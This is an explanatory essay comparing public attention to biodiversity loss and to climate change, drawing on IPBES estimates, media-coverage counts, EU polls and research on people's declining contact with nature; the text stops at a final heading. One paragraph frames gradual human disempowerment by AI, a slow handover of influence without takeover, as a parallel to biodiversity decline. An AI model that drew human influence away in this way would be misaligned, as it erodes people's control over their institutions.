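# Why biodiversity loss draws less attention than climate change, and whether human losses to AI will go unnoticed in the same way

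## Biodiversity loss, climate change and what makes a problem salient

Biodiversity is the variety of life at three levels: genes within species, species, and ecosystems. This follows the legal definition in *Article 2. Use of Terms* of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on conserving nature. Variety can be lost at one level but not at another. A species that shrinks from a million animals to a few hundred still exists, but it has lost much of the genetic variety that might have helped it survive a new disease. A country can replace an old forest with a plantation and lose an ecosystem without any species dying out, provided they all also live elsewhere.

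Biodiversity is declining at all three levels (genes, species and ecosystems), and some of the scientists who assess it consider the decline a danger to human society comparable to climate change. Yet it gets much less attention from the public and politicians. Explanations include city life, which keeps people away from wild animals and plants, and the lack of a single measure like global temperature.

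### What the world is losing

The best-known figure is that about one million animal and plant species face extinction. It comes from the 2019 Global Assessment by IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which does for biodiversity roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. Nobody counted a million species. Andy Purvis's *A million threatened species?*, a set of answers to critics by a biologist who worked on the estimate, lays out the calculation. It starts from the Red List, in which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species by their risk of extinction. Across the groups that IUCN has assessed, about 25% of species on average count as threatened. Insects seem to fare better, so IPBES assumed 10% for them. It took the total number of animal and plant species to be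 8.1 million, of which 5.5 million are insects. The sum then runs:

- 10% of 5.5 million insects is 550,000.
- 25% of 2.6 million other species is 650,000 (Purvis has 625,000, apparently a slip).

That makes about 1.2 million, which IPBES gave as one million because the inputs are too rough to support a more precise figure.

Taxonomists have described only about 1.7 million animal and plant species. Estimates of the true total run from 3 million to over 100 million, and Purvis puts most of the careful recent estimates between 5 and 20 million. If the proportions above hold, 5 million species would mean about 740,000 threatened species, and 20 million would mean about 3 million.

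The other weak point in the IPBES estimate is its figure of 10% for insects. Hochkirch, Bilz and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-taxon analysis of European Red Lists reveals major threats to biodiversity*, analysed 14,669 European species and found that 24% of the invertebrates were threatened. Using that share in the IPBES calculation roughly doubles the total, to 1.97 million, give or take 230,000. The sample is not random, because it covers only Europe and the choice of groups to assess there depended on funders' priorities. Still, where a group has both a European and a global assessment, the two tend to agree. For example, 15.7% of dragonflies and damselflies are threatened in Europe and 16.1% worldwide. The IPBES estimate of one million looks more likely to be too low than too high.

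10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Climate change and biodiversity loss amplify each other's impacts* estimates that 3 to 6 million or more species are under threat even in intermediate climate scenarios. This is more than the IPBES estimate of how many species are in danger now, but it does not revise that estimate, because it concerns what warming could do.

A species counts as "threatened" if the Red List grades it Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. According to Purvis, a species in the mildest grade, Vulnerable, has at least a 10% chance of dying out within a century. At that rate, half of all Vulnerable species would be gone in about 600 years. That is slow for a news story, but some 1,700 times the natural rate of extinction. Far fewer species have been recorded as extinct. When Purvis wrote, the total since 1500 was under 900, including about 1.5% of all birds and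 mammals. Biologists declare a species extinct only after searching its whole range without finding it, so the record lags behind the losses, often by decades, and most species are never searched for in this way.

Counts of named threatened species can also mislead because they rise as more species are assessed. In 2019 the Red List held a little over 27,000 threatened species. By July 2026 it held nearly 50,000, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). Most of the increase came from assessing more species. IUCN had assessed nearly 100,000 species at the earlier date and 175,909 at the later one, and the threatened share stayed at a little over a quarter.

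Species can also persist in much smaller numbers. The Living Planet Index tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians around the world, and WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* puts their average decline between 1970 and 2022 at 73%. The index averages proportional changes, so a colony of ten birds that loses nine can count as much as a herd of ten thousand that loses nine thousand. The figure therefore does not mean that 73% of wild animals have disappeared. People often misunderstand or misreport it, as Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) pointed out when the previous edition gave the same percentage. About half of the populations in the index are stable or growing, but steep declines among the rest lower the average.

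Nitnaware reported in December 2026 that the world's sei whale population had roughly tripled since the 1970s under international protection (*Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*).

Figures for ecosystems depend heavily on what counts as damage. Bhardwaj (2019), in *Biodiversity Loss Is as Big a Crisis as Climate Change*, an interview with the IPBES co-chair Sandra Díaz, cites the Global Assessment's finding that people have significantly altered about three-quarters of the land and two-thirds of the ocean. Dunne (2022), in *Can climate change and biodiversity loss be tackled together?*, gives 70% for land and 87% for the ocean. By either set of figures, people have changed most of the planet's surface, but these figures don't measure how much of the original life remains there. Researchers try to estimate that with a separate measure, the Biodiversity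 Intactness Index.

### The five drivers

Biologists sort the direct causes of the loss, which they call drivers, under five heads:

1. Changes in the use of land and sea, above all the clearing of habitat for farming.
2. Overexploitation: hunting, fishing and logging faster than populations can replace themselves.
3. Climate change.
4. Pollution.
5. Invasive species, which people carry into new regions on purpose or by accident.

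The main threats to biodiversity differ between groups of species. Hochkirch and colleagues found that changes in farmland and plantations were the biggest threat to European species overall and affected plants and invertebrates most. Overexploitation matters more for vertebrates, especially fish. Pollution does much of its harm in fresh water. A policy that reduces one threat may therefore do nothing for species harmed mainly by another.

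Climate change ranks below land use as a pressure on biodiversity today, but its share is growing. Dunne cites a 2018 projection that it will become the largest pressure by 2070. Dunne also cites IPCC estimates that 9% of species are likely to face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5C of warming and 15% at 5C. The upper bound at 5C is 48%, so the estimates for hotter scenarios are very uncertain.

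Biodiversity loss also worsens climate change, because forests and other ecosystems absorb carbon and tend to store less of it as they lose species. 10 New Insights in Climate Science reports one estimate that the projected loss of plant species could release between 7 and 146 billion tonnes of carbon in the coming decades. The range is very wide, but a release at the upper end would use up a substantial part of what humanity can still emit before warming passes 1.5C or 2C.

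Climate change is one of the five drivers of biodiversity loss, which makes attention to the two problems harder to compare. For example, when hot seas bleached corals across 91% of the Great Barrier Reef in 2022, a newspaper that ran the story under "climate" was also reporting the decline of an ecosystem.

### In what sense the two problems are comparable

The claim that biodiversity loss is as serious as climate change is usually about consequences for people. The Nation (Thailand)'s *A million species threatened with extinction, are we one of them?* quotes Robert Watson, who chaired the 2019 meeting at which governments approved the summary of the IPBES assessment, as saying that the damage to nature threatens society "at least as much as climate change". LUCSUS, a sustainability research centre at Lund University, makes a broader claim in its summary of the assessment, that the loss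 matters as much as rising temperatures for life on earth. Both claims are judgements by people who know the evidence well, not calculated results.

Nobody can do the calculation at present, because biodiversity loss and climate change have no common unit. Scientists can track the pace of climate change through global temperature and greenhouse gas emissions. Dunne notes that measuring the human impact on biodiversity is far more complex, because people harm it in so many different ways.

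WWF estimates that about half of world GDP, some $58 trillion in 2023, comes from work that depends in some way on nature. That figure measures exposure and doesn't predict the cost of losing biodiversity, just as the total value of a city's houses doesn't predict next year's fire damage. Comparing it with an estimate of climate damages would be misleading because the two measure different things.

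Biodiversity loss and climate change are best understood as loosely comparable. Both are global, both are hard or impossible to reverse, and both threaten things people depend on, such as crops, clean water and protection from floods. Some doubt that the human stakes are equal. But the gap in attention would be puzzling even if biodiversity loss were only half as serious as climate change, because one would still expect it to get about half as much attention.

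### Four things that pass for awareness

One can easily claim that people "don't care" about biodiversity, or find a poll in which most say they do. Disputes about whether people care often conflate four different things.

- **Knowing of the problem.** A person has heard that species are disappearing and can say roughly what the word "biodiversity" means.
- **Calling it serious when asked.** A pollster names the problem and the person agrees that it is grave. Agreement costs nothing, and the question itself has just brought the subject to mind.
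- **Ranking it above other problems.** The person has to choose, so that a vote for biodiversity is a vote taken from health care, prices or the climate. An open question ("what is the most important problem facing the country?") is harder still, because the person must think of the subject unprompted.
- **Attending to it day to day.** People search for it, talk about it and read about it, editors give it space, and parliaments give it time, in ordinary weeks as well as in the week of a big report.

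Salience here means how readily an issue comes to people's minds and competes for their attention. Someone can know that insects are declining, sincerely tell a pollster that this is very serious, and not think of it again for a year. The issue has low salience for them, and a campaign that only supplies more facts may not raise it.

The million-species figure made headlines around the world in May 2019 and drew attacks on its credibility. *Biodiversity and species extinction*, an article by two contributors to the assessment, later examined those attacks for lessons about how to present such numbers. Purvis thinks the figure spread because threatened species resonate with the media and the public in a way that degraded habitats perhaps do not. Díaz told Bhardwaj a week after the release that the amount of public attention had been a pleasant surprise. The response shows that news about biodiversity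 can reach a very large audience, but not whether anyone was still thinking about the subject by the autumn.

### Three tests for an explanation

Almost any feature of biodiversity loss can sound like the reason people overlook it. It is slow, it is complicated, much of it happens far away. To sort the explanations that work from those that merely sound right, one can put three questions to each proposed cause:

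1. Does it hold for biodiversity but not for climate?
2. Does it fit the dates of the attention gap, that is, of the measured difference in coverage, searches and political time between the two problems?
3. Does attention rise where the cause is absent?

Warming is also slow, and carbon dioxide is invisible, so neither slowness nor invisibility can by itself explain why biodiversity loss draws less attention than climate change. Both traits may well reduce attention to both problems. Often the difference will be one of degree, since the same cause can affect attention to both problems but affect one much more strongly.

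Dates matter because people were destroying wildlife long before newspapers existed. A cause that was equally present throughout cannot explain on its own why a gap in attention opened, or widened, in a particular decade. The explanation must also include something that changed.

Answering the question about absent causes means comparing cases within biodiversity loss. If people overlook species because they never encounter them, people who do encounter them should pay more attention. If they overlook the loss because it lacks dramatic events, a dramatic event should attract media coverage. This is the most informative of the three questions and the easiest to get wrong, because places and species differ in many ways at once. For example, birdwatchers notice the decline of birds, but they were already interested in birds, so seeing birds often may not be the reason they notice.

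Asked why people discussed biodiversity less than climate, Díaz answered that IPBES is much younger than IPCC, which has decades of history behind it. The two problems do differ in this way, and if the difference explains the gap in attention, the gap should have begun to close once IPBES produced its first global assessment. The burst of coverage in May 2019 fits this prediction, but one week is weak evidence of a lasting change. Only measurements of attention over many years could show whether the gap has narrowed.

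Much public worry about AI concerns sudden harm, such as an accident, an attack or a machine that seizes control, but some losses might be gradual. Workers could hand over tasks one at a time until little of their role is left, and a profession could lose a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice (deskilling). Courts, schools or newsrooms might keep their names and buildings while people decide less and less of what happens inside them. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, many small handovers like these add up to a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a takeover at any point. If that happened, there might be no day on which anyone could say the loss had occurred. The history of biodiversity is one place to look for how people respond, or fail to respond, to such a decline.

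## How large the attention gap is

The size of the attention gap depends on how it is measured. In twelve large English-language newspapers, climate change got up to eight times as much coverage as biodiversity in 2016. In French and Belgian news in 2025 and 2026, it got less than twice as much. When pollsters ask Europeans about either problem on its own, the great majority express concern.

### Twelve newspapers, 1991 to 2016

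*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues, 2018) searched a press database for articles published between January 1991 and December 2016 in four newspapers each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, including The New York Times, The Globe and Mail and The Guardian. Articles counted as climate coverage if they contained "climate change", "global warming" or "IPCC", and as biodiversity coverage if they contained "biodiversity", "endangered species", "IPBES" or "ecosystem services" (the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination). The study excluded articles that matched both searches.

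Over the whole period, the newspapers ran 3.3 times as many articles on climate as on biodiversity, and the ratio reached eight in 2016. There was no statistically detectable difference before 2000. The gap opened in 2000 and grew continuously from 2003, with a similar pattern in all three countries. Two of the usual explanations do not easily account for this timing, because most people in these countries already lived in cities by then and species had always been hard to count.

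Faster growth in climate research does not explain the eightfold gap in newspaper coverage. From 2006, the yearly number of scientific papers rose by about 1,725 each year for climate and by 672 for biodiversity. That difference is too small to account for the gap, which had also opened six years earlier. Newspaper coverage of climate rose and fell roughly in line with research funding and the number of scientific papers, but coverage of biodiversity had no relation to either.

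Legagneux and colleagues then looked for months in which coverage spiked and compared them with a list of 66 events they had drawn up beforehand, such as UN climate conferences. Of the 17 spikes in climate coverage, 14 coincided with a listed event, compared with 5 of the 15 spikes in biodiversity coverage. A different list might have matched more of the spikes, and because biodiversity gets less coverage, its spikes are also more likely to be due to chance. Still, the difference is large, and it may partly explain the gap in attention, since news depends heavily on events.

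### What the keywords miss

The researchers had doubts about their search terms. Climate change goes by two or three names, but an article about dying bees, overfished cod or a felled forest may never use the word "biodiversity", and no list can include every species and habitat. They tried other terms, such as "mass extinction", "species extinction" and "invasive species", and reported similar results without giving the numbers. Their data also showed no particular rise in coverage when IPBES released its assessment of pollinators, even though the loss of pollinators got a lot of media attention at the time. They had left out television, blogs and social media, where some of that coverage may have appeared.

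Keyword searches miss climate stories too. *Médias & climat* (2026), by French-speaking Belgium's broadcasting regulator, the CSA, compared how often television news used the words "climatic" and "heatwave" during the heatwaves of 2025. The ratio of "climatic" to "heatwave" was almost seven times as high in French-speaking Belgium as in France. Many French reports on the heat presumably never mentioned the climate, so a search for "climate change" would have missed them.

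A less obvious problem is the exclusion of articles that mentioned both subjects, which always raises the ratio of the larger subject to the smaller. If newspapers ran 330 articles on climate alone, 100 on biodiversity alone and 50 on both, the ratio would be 3.3 without the shared articles and about 2.5 (380 to 150) if they counted towards both subjects.

The true ratio in 2016 was therefore probably below eight. Such errors are less likely to explain why a gap that was absent in the 1990s appeared and then grew for more than a decade, because the search terms and the rule about shared articles did not change.

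### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Media monitors in France and Belgium use a much longer list of words. Software transcribes news programmes, searches the text and counts each term it finds as 20 seconds of airtime. "Pesticides", "agroforestry" and "national park" all count towards biodiversity, and a single term can count towards several topics. The French figures below come from *« Combien » les médias traitent-ils de biodiversité ?* (2026), a report by Reporters d'Espoirs, an association that promotes journalism about solutions. The Belgian figures are preliminary and cover five channels.

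| News coverage | Climate | Biodiversity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| French TV and radio, April 2023 to May 2025 (Reporters d'Espoirs) | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| French TV and radio, June 2025 to May 2026 (Reporters d'Espoirs) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.4 |
| French press, June 2025 to May 2026 (Reporters d'Espoirs) | 4.1% | 3.0% | 1.4 |
| Belgian French-language TV, October 2024 to October 2025 (CSA) | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.2 |

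Climate gets more attention than biodiversity in every row, but the ratio is always far below eight to one. In France, news coverage differs more between public and private channels than between the two problems. Public broadcasters gave biodiversity 3.4% of their news time in the latest year, twice the share on private channels.

Much of this biodiversity coverage is also climate coverage. The French monitors track three environmental crises (climate, biodiversity and natural resources), which together took up 5.0% of broadcast news in the latest year. But the separate figures for climate and biodiversity add up to 6.3%, so at least 1.3 percentage points, half of the time credited to biodiversity, must have counted as both. Excluding the shared time, as Legagneux and colleagues excluded shared articles, leaves climate ahead by at least 1.8 to one.

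The same overlap explains some of the apparent narrowing in France. Climate change rose from 5% of broadcasters' mentions of the causes of biodiversity loss in the earlier period to 39% in the latest year. Coverage of biodiversity now peaks during heatwaves, droughts and fires, and it reached its highest recorded level in June 2026, which Reporters d'Espoirs attributes to a heatwave. Biodiversity is getting more airtime, but much of it comes with news about the weather. It is also unclear when the gap began to narrow. CSA puts the French ratio at 1.45 for the year beginning in October 2024, so either the narrowing started well before June 2025 or the two sets of figures are not quite comparable.

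Coverage can also mention nature without reporting its decline. Only about 4% of French broadcast coverage of biodiversity, and 3% of press coverage, concerned the consequences of its loss. In Belgium the figure was about 6%, and CSA suspects that much of the coverage there is about "nature" in general and not about a crisis. Consequences made up nearly 30% of climate mentions on Belgian television in August 2025, though there were heatwaves that month. The narrow newspaper search is therefore probably the better guide to how often people hear of biodiversity loss as a named problem, while the broad search better shows how often they hear about anything connected with it.

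The gap can also shrink because climate coverage falls. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) found that climate coverage across 131 news sources in 59 countries fell by 14% in 2025, to 38% below its 2021 peak. In German online media, climate took 0.9% of attention in the first quarter of 2026, down from 2.3% in 2019, according to Climate Matters' *German media* (2026). In France, by contrast, coverage of the environment on television and radio was 32% higher in 2025 than in 2015, according to *Comment l'environnement s'est installé dans l'information ?* from INA, the national broadcasting archive. French figures are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world, and they cannot show whether the ratio of eight still holds in the English-language press.

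### Summits and searches

Summits allow a cleaner comparison, since both problems have a UN treaty and a regular conference of its members, known as a COP. Mammides and Campos-Arceiz (2025) compared coverage of the COP15 biodiversity summit, and online searches for it, with those for the COP27 climate summit and for the singer Taylor Swift. In France, QuotaClimat and Data For Good's *Coupe du monde du Qatar vs COP 15 biodiversité dans les médias* (2022) compared COP15 with the men's football World Cup. Over two weeks in late 2022, the World Cup took up 6.3% of French airtime and COP15 took up 0.3%. In the morning radio shows and main television bulletins, the shares were 8.1% and 0.7%. Almost any subject would get far less coverage than a World Cup with France in it, so these figures show how little airtime the summit got but not whether a climate summit would have got more.

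Other meetings about nature have attracted a lot of coverage. During the next biodiversity summit, COP16, in October 2024, biodiversity briefly overtook climate on Belgian television, although it did not in France. In June 2025 the UN Ocean Conference brought a record 64 heads of state to Nice. Environmental subjects took up 6.8% of French broadcast news that month, more than during the climate summits COP28 (5.8%) and COP29 (5.1%), according to Focus 2030 (2025). French media had a special reason to cover a conference in their own country, and a heatwave at the end of the month probably added to the total. Even so, a meeting about the sea can evidently attract as much coverage as one about the climate when leaders attend and it is held nearby.

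Google searches provide the best evidence against a large gap. Mongabay's *Google searches reveal public interest in conservation is rising* (2018) reports a study in which searches about biodiversity conservation were initially more common than searches about climate change. Climate searches began to rise in 2007, perhaps because of the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, and caught up. The two were at similar levels for the last five years of the study. The ecologist Stuart Pimm, who was not involved, thought the overall conclusions were right but noted that Google's relative figures are difficult to turn into absolute numbers. The result also depends on which searches one assigns to each topic, just as the newspaper ratio does.

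Searching for a topic may not reflect much concern about it. The University of Oxford's *Public is more interested in nature, but not enough to act* (2023) reports that searches related to biodiversity rose around the world between 2013 and 2020, while interest in actions to save nature declined. Someone who looks up "ecosystem" for a school essay adds to the figure for biodiversity searches but not to the one for interest in action.

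### What people say when asked

In February and March 2026, the European Commission surveyed about 26,500 people in all 27 EU member states about biodiversity, as part of its regular Eurobarometer series of opinion polls. *Biodiversity, more than 9 out of 10 Europeans push for protection* (Casadei, 2026) reports that 96% agreed that people have a responsibility to look after nature, and 94% considered biodiversity and healthy nature essential for long-term economic development. Only 55% said they knew what biodiversity was, so at least 41% accepted a responsibility for nature without saying they knew the term.

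The share who accept this responsibility was also 96% in the previous survey, in 2018, according to EU Reporter. Understanding of the term seems to have grown since then. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Poll shows that consciousness about biodiversity is up* reports that in 2018, 71% had heard of it but only two in five said they understood it. The 2018 survey included the United Kingdom, and the wording of the question may have changed, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But if more people have learned what biodiversity means, this has not increased the share who say that nature matters, because nearly everyone already said so.

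The survey also asked about threats. CDE Almería's *Eurobarometer shows continued public support for biodiversity protection across Europe* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's announcement, lists the three that most people recognised:

- Pollution, whether of the air, the soil or water: 94%.
- Disasters that people cause, for example an oil spill or a factory accident: 92%.
- The conversion of land for farming or towns: 90%.

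These ratings are so close together that their order means little. Oddly, oil spills rate as highly as habitat clearing, which does far more damage to species on land. In 2018, too, people recognised intensive farming and overfishing less readily than pollution, disasters and climate change.

French news has a similar slant. In the latest year, pollution made up 45% of broadcast mentions of the five drivers of biodiversity loss, habitat destruction 10% and overexploitation 4%. Reporters d'Espoirs compares these figures with the French government's estimates of each driver's share of the loss, which are 14%, 30% and 23%. Broadcasters may have taught the public to think of pollution first, or both broadcasters and the public may find pollution the easiest cause to picture.

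The nearest equivalent for climate is a survey of 26,319 people in early 2025. The European Commission's *Climate change* (2025) reports that 85% of them called climate change a serious problem, including 37% who called it very serious. The higher figure for biodiversity, 96%, does not show that Europeans care more about nature. People in that survey were responding to a moral statement that hardly anyone would reject, whereas those in the climate survey were judging how serious a problem is, and 14% of them did not accept that people are causing climate change.

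### When people have to choose

One question in the climate survey covers both climate change and the loss of nature. Interviewers showed people a list of world problems and asked which were the most serious. On average, people picked about four. Armed conflict came first with 61%, followed by poverty, hunger and lack of drinking water with 50%. Climate change and the economic situation each got 47%. "Deterioration of nature" came seventh, with 33%.

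A ratio of 1.4 is a real gap, but it is far smaller than a ratio of eight. The wording may have narrowed the gap, since many people who understand "deterioration of nature" do not understand "biodiversity loss".

The ranking also varies widely between countries. More people chose nature than climate in Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. In Sweden 77% chose climate and 39% nature, and in Denmark 73% and 38%. Czechs were as likely as Danes to choose nature, but only 30% of them chose climate. In much of northern Europe the gap comes from unusually high concern about the climate, while concern about nature is close to or above the European average.

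The two concerns do not seem to crowd each other out. Among people who consider climate change a serious problem, 35% also picked the deterioration of nature, compared with 18% of those who don't. In the second group, 12% picked climate change, fewer than picked nature.

Public budgets are another measure of priority. The EU has committed 30% of its total spending up to 2027 to climate-related initiatives. Casadei reports that it aims to spend 10% of its budget on biodiversity by 2027. The shares may overlap, since restoring a peat bog, for example, serves both purposes, and both are commitments rather than records of actual spending. In the United States and Canada, Legagneux and colleagues found that public funding grew by $107 million a year for climate research between 1991 and 2016, and by $45 million a year for biodiversity research. A smaller budget doesn't prove a lower priority,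 because replacing power stations and heating systems is expensive. But the ratio of two or three to one in these figures is wider than the gap in how serious Europeans say the two problems are.

The gap is thus mainly in attention and priority, and much less in stated concern. In Europe, at least, concern about nature is already at 96%, so campaigns to persuade people that nature matters are arguing for something most people already accept. It is harder to get people to think about nature when a war, a food bill or a heatwave is competing for their attention.

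## Losing everyday contact with nature

Most people in rich countries live in towns and see few wild species in an ordinary week, so they may not miss the ones that disappear. Robert Michael Pyle, an American butterfly specialist, called this loss of direct, everyday contact with nature the "extinction of experience". He first used the phrase in the 1970s and returned to it in his 1993 memoir, *The Thunder Tree*. Critics of digital life have since adopted the phrase.

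Pyle explains in *Nature matrix* (2003) that the process starts with the loss of common species. The species that matter are those within a person's "radius of reach", which is shorter for small children, the very old, the poor and disabled people. If frogs vanish from the only pond a child can walk to, that child loses contact with frogs, even if they are common in the next county. The neighbourhood becomes duller and the child takes less interest in it. People who grow up knowing few species are then less likely to act when more species disappear. Pyle asked what the extinction of a condor could mean to "a child who has never known a wren". He also thought a vacant lot could be worth more than a nature reserve, because children can dig and catch things there, while reserves often have fences, fixed paths and rules against nets.

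Pyle tried to measure the process with butterflies in four American urban areas: Staten Island, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Aurora, a fast-growing suburb of Denver. He divided the percentage of butterfly species that had died out locally by the area and the length of time, then multiplied by 1,000. Aurora scored four orders of magnitude higher than the older, larger cities. But the formula favours this result. If two cities lose the same share of their butterfly species over the same period, the one with a tenth of the area scores ten times as high. The formula also doesn't measure what residents saw or felt, and Pyle suggested comparing its results with changes in their attitudes.

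### The loop

The ecologists Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston turned Pyle's idea into a more explicit model. Soga and Gaston (2016), in *Extinction of experience*, describe a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. People have fewer opportunities to meet nature, because they live in cities or because local wildlife has declined. They may also have less inclination to seek it out, which Soga and Gaston call "orientation".
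2. They therefore have less contact with it.
3. They become less attached to nature, know less about it and value it less. They also lose some of the benefits of contact for their health.
4. They do less to support conservation, for example through donations, votes or volunteering.
5. Less nature survives near people's homes, and fewer adults encourage children to explore what is left. Both opportunity and inclination shrink again.

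There is decent evidence for some of these links. In a survey of more than 1,000 primary school pupils in China, rural children visited natural places more often than children in city centres. In southwest China, people knew less about woodland bird species in places where those species had died out, and young people knew the least. In Brisbane, people's emotional connection to nature influenced how often they used parks more than the amount of green space in their neighbourhood did, so building a park near people who have little interest in parks may not change much.

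The step from weaker public support to less nature nearby is more speculative. Soga and Gaston quote J. R. Miller, who asked in a 2005 article whether people who see nature as irrelevant to their lives will pay to protect it. In Hong Kong, people who visited urban green spaces more often were willing to pay more to restore lost ones. But the survival of a meadow at the edge of a city also depends on land prices and the demand for housing, so a neighbourhood of keen naturalists can still lose one.

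### From parents to children

*Breaking the intergenerational cycle of extinction of experience* (Soga and Gaston, 2026) describes two ways the loop could also continue from one generation to the next. Parents who have had little contact with nature may pass on the same kind of life by choosing a home with little greenery, keeping a garden that supports little wildlife, or keeping their children out of woods because they feel uneasy there themselves. Parents who know nature well may be unable to give their children the same contact, because developers have built over the meadow, the family has moved to a city, or the neighbours think it unsafe for children to roam.

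Families also tend to stay near where they grew up or move to similar places, so children often grow up in surroundings like those their parents knew. There is some early evidence that the desire to be in nature is partly heritable, so parents who love nature may pass that on through their genes as well as through the surroundings they provide.

Soga and Gaston present this as a conceptual framework and acknowledge that direct evidence for it is limited, especially on genes. They know of no study that directly shows how far genes and surroundings together shape people's contact with nature. There is better evidence for ordinary family influence. Parents' attitudes affect where children are allowed to go, how far from home they can go, and how much they want to go. Children can also influence their parents, so a school that interests children in wildlife might interest their parents too.

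### Is contact falling?

Writers on conservation often take the decline in contact with nature for granted. Cazalis, Loreau and Barragan-Jason (2023) screened 1,457 papers for *A global synthesis of trends in human experience of nature* and found only 18 that measured a trend over time. Of these, 11 concerned direct experience, such as visits to parks, and seven concerned nature in books, films and other cultural products.

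The findings on direct experience were mixed. Visits to national parks in the United States fell by a quarter over 24 years, and visits to parks or other public land also declined in Japan and Spain. But a study of 280 protected areas worldwide found rising visits in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and people's use of green spaces in Singapore showed no clear change. Cazalis and colleagues pooled the results that could be combined and found no significant overall trend. Both pooled estimates showed a decline, but they drew on so few studies that the results were compatible with a steep fall, no change or an increase.

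Nature has declined more clearly in cultural products, where the pooled trend was significant. Words for nature have become rarer in English-language fiction, song lyrics and film storylines since 1950. Animals and natural settings became less common in American children's picture books between 1938 and 2008, and Disney and Pixar films showed a similar decline. These studies measured what the products contained, not how people spent their time. Someone who watches wildlife documentaries every evening still sees plenty of nature on screen, even if songs mention it less.

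Nearly all this research comes from rich countries, so Cazalis and colleagues estimated people's opportunities for contact with nature worldwide. The urban share of the world's population rose from 33.6% in 1960 to 55.7% in 2019. Between 2000 and 2020, the average distance from people's homes to the nearest area with little human impact grew by 7%, to 9.7 kilometres. Urban tree cover shrank in 125 of the 133 countries that had a substantial amount of it. All three trends suggest that contact is falling, but none measures it, since people can live near a forest without visiting it.

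Cazalis and colleagues distinguish intentional contact with nature, such as tracking a deer, from incidental contact, such as seeing one on the way home. Even good data on park visits would miss incidental contact, which reaches everybody, whereas people who seek out deer probably care about nature already. If incidental contact has become rarer, the effect on the general public could be large even if the parks are full.

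Pritchard et al. (2025) report that a 2023 synthesis by Soga and Gaston found that people's connectedness to nature had changed differently in different places. In 2026, Soga and Gaston nevertheless described the decline in nature experience as ongoing and global, which goes beyond the evidence. Contact has probably fallen in some rich countries, and there is good evidence that children in Japan encounter fewer wild plants and animals than earlier generations did. Elsewhere, nobody has measured contact well enough to tell whether it has fallen.

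For the longest comparison, *Are Children Actually Losing Contact with Nature*, Novotný, Zimová and colleagues (2021) reused a questionnaire from 1900. Surprisingly, they found that children now have more experience of nature overall. Children have done less traditional farm work but have had more of the experiences that come from recreation and field trips. Cazalis and colleagues counted 16 of the 31 experiences as having become more common, including seeing a hedgehog, and nine as having become rarer, including seeing a skylark. The other six, such as observing a cuckoo, showed no clear trend.

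This survey is weaker evidence than its span of more than a century suggests. Novotný and colleagues compared 150 German children in 1900 with 331 Czech children in 2015, so some of the differences may be between countries. The modern version added a third answer, "No, I've only seen it on TV/a computer", and part of the reported increase came from this second-hand experience. Above all, the questions asked whether a child had *ever* seen a bird of prey in flight or picked fruit from a tree. A child who did so once on a school trip would give the same answer as one who does so every week, so the survey could easily miss a loss of everyday contact.

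Clayton, Colléony and colleagues (2017), in *Transformation of Experience*, agree that contact has declined but think "extinction" is the wrong word. In their view, experience of nature is changing along with work, home life and technology. People who no longer work with nature for a living plan activities to experience it, or watch it through documentaries and webcams. They also point out that contact can be unpleasant. A farmer who loses sheep to wolves may well become less keen on conservation.

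### Does contact produce concern?

People who have more contact with nature tend to do more to protect it. Soga and Gaston (2024) found this in *Do people who experience more nature act more to protect it*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. They suggest that contact makes people fonder of nature, more aware of its decline and more public-spirited in general.

*Feeling* connected to nature has a fairly strong link with environmentally friendly behaviour. *Meta‐analysis of human connection to nature and proenvironmental behavior* (2019) covered 37 samples with 13,237 people and found a correlation of 0.42, which means that differences in connection are associated with about 18% of the variation in behaviour. But feeling connected to nature is not the same as having contact with it. People also reported their own behaviour, so someone who likes to think of themselves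 as green may give high answers to both sets of questions.

A larger problem is that people who care about nature may seek it out. The Brisbane study suggests this, since attachment to nature affected park visits more than the supply of greenery did. Parents may also influence both a child's contact with nature and her later concern for it. Suppose a woman who went birdwatching with her mother every weekend now gives money to a bird charity. She may give because of the walks, the conversations at dinner or a temperament she inherited. In studies that ask adults about their childhood, committed environmentalists may also remember more of their time in the woods.

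Much less evidence avoids these problems. Soga and Gaston's 2016 review cites research on children's summer camps in which a few days outdoors had lasting effects on attachment to nature, ecological beliefs and willingness to act. This is better evidence than a survey of adults' habits and opinions, because the time outdoors came before the change in attitudes. However, families choose which camp to send a child to, and people who say they are willing to act may not do so. Some experiments have compared real forest walks with virtual ones, but those that Cazalis and colleagues discuss measured mood and well-being, not concern about species. In their 2026 framework, Soga and Gaston call for studies that follow families over time and for research on what happens when a city adds or removes green space. Such work could show how much of the correlation is causal.

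Some people have plenty of contact with nature but little concern for it. *From nature experience to pro-conservation action* found that younger participants felt less related to nature than older ones, though they visited green areas about as often. It also cites studies of dog walkers whose time outdoors in all weathers had not made them more knowledgeable about nature or more concerned for the environment. Pyle thought much modern contact too shallow to count. He gave the examples of competitive birdwatchers who treat each species as a point to score and tourists who tick off the Grand Canyon from a motorhome. He may be right about them, but if contact only counts when it leads to concern, no evidence could contradict the theory.

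Contact with nature probably increases concern, but by less than the correlations suggest. In Europe, at least, nearly everyone accepts a responsibility to look after nature, so a lack of concern is not the main thing that needs explaining. If losing contact with nature were eroding people's values quickly, the share who accept this responsibility should have fallen between 2018 and 2026.

Loss of contact could more plausibly affect how readily nature comes to mind, and this version of the theory does not need contact to change anyone's values. Someone who hears swifts over the street each May is reminded that they exist and may wonder one year why there are so few, but someone who has never noticed a swift gets no such reminder.

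### Weather as contact with the climate

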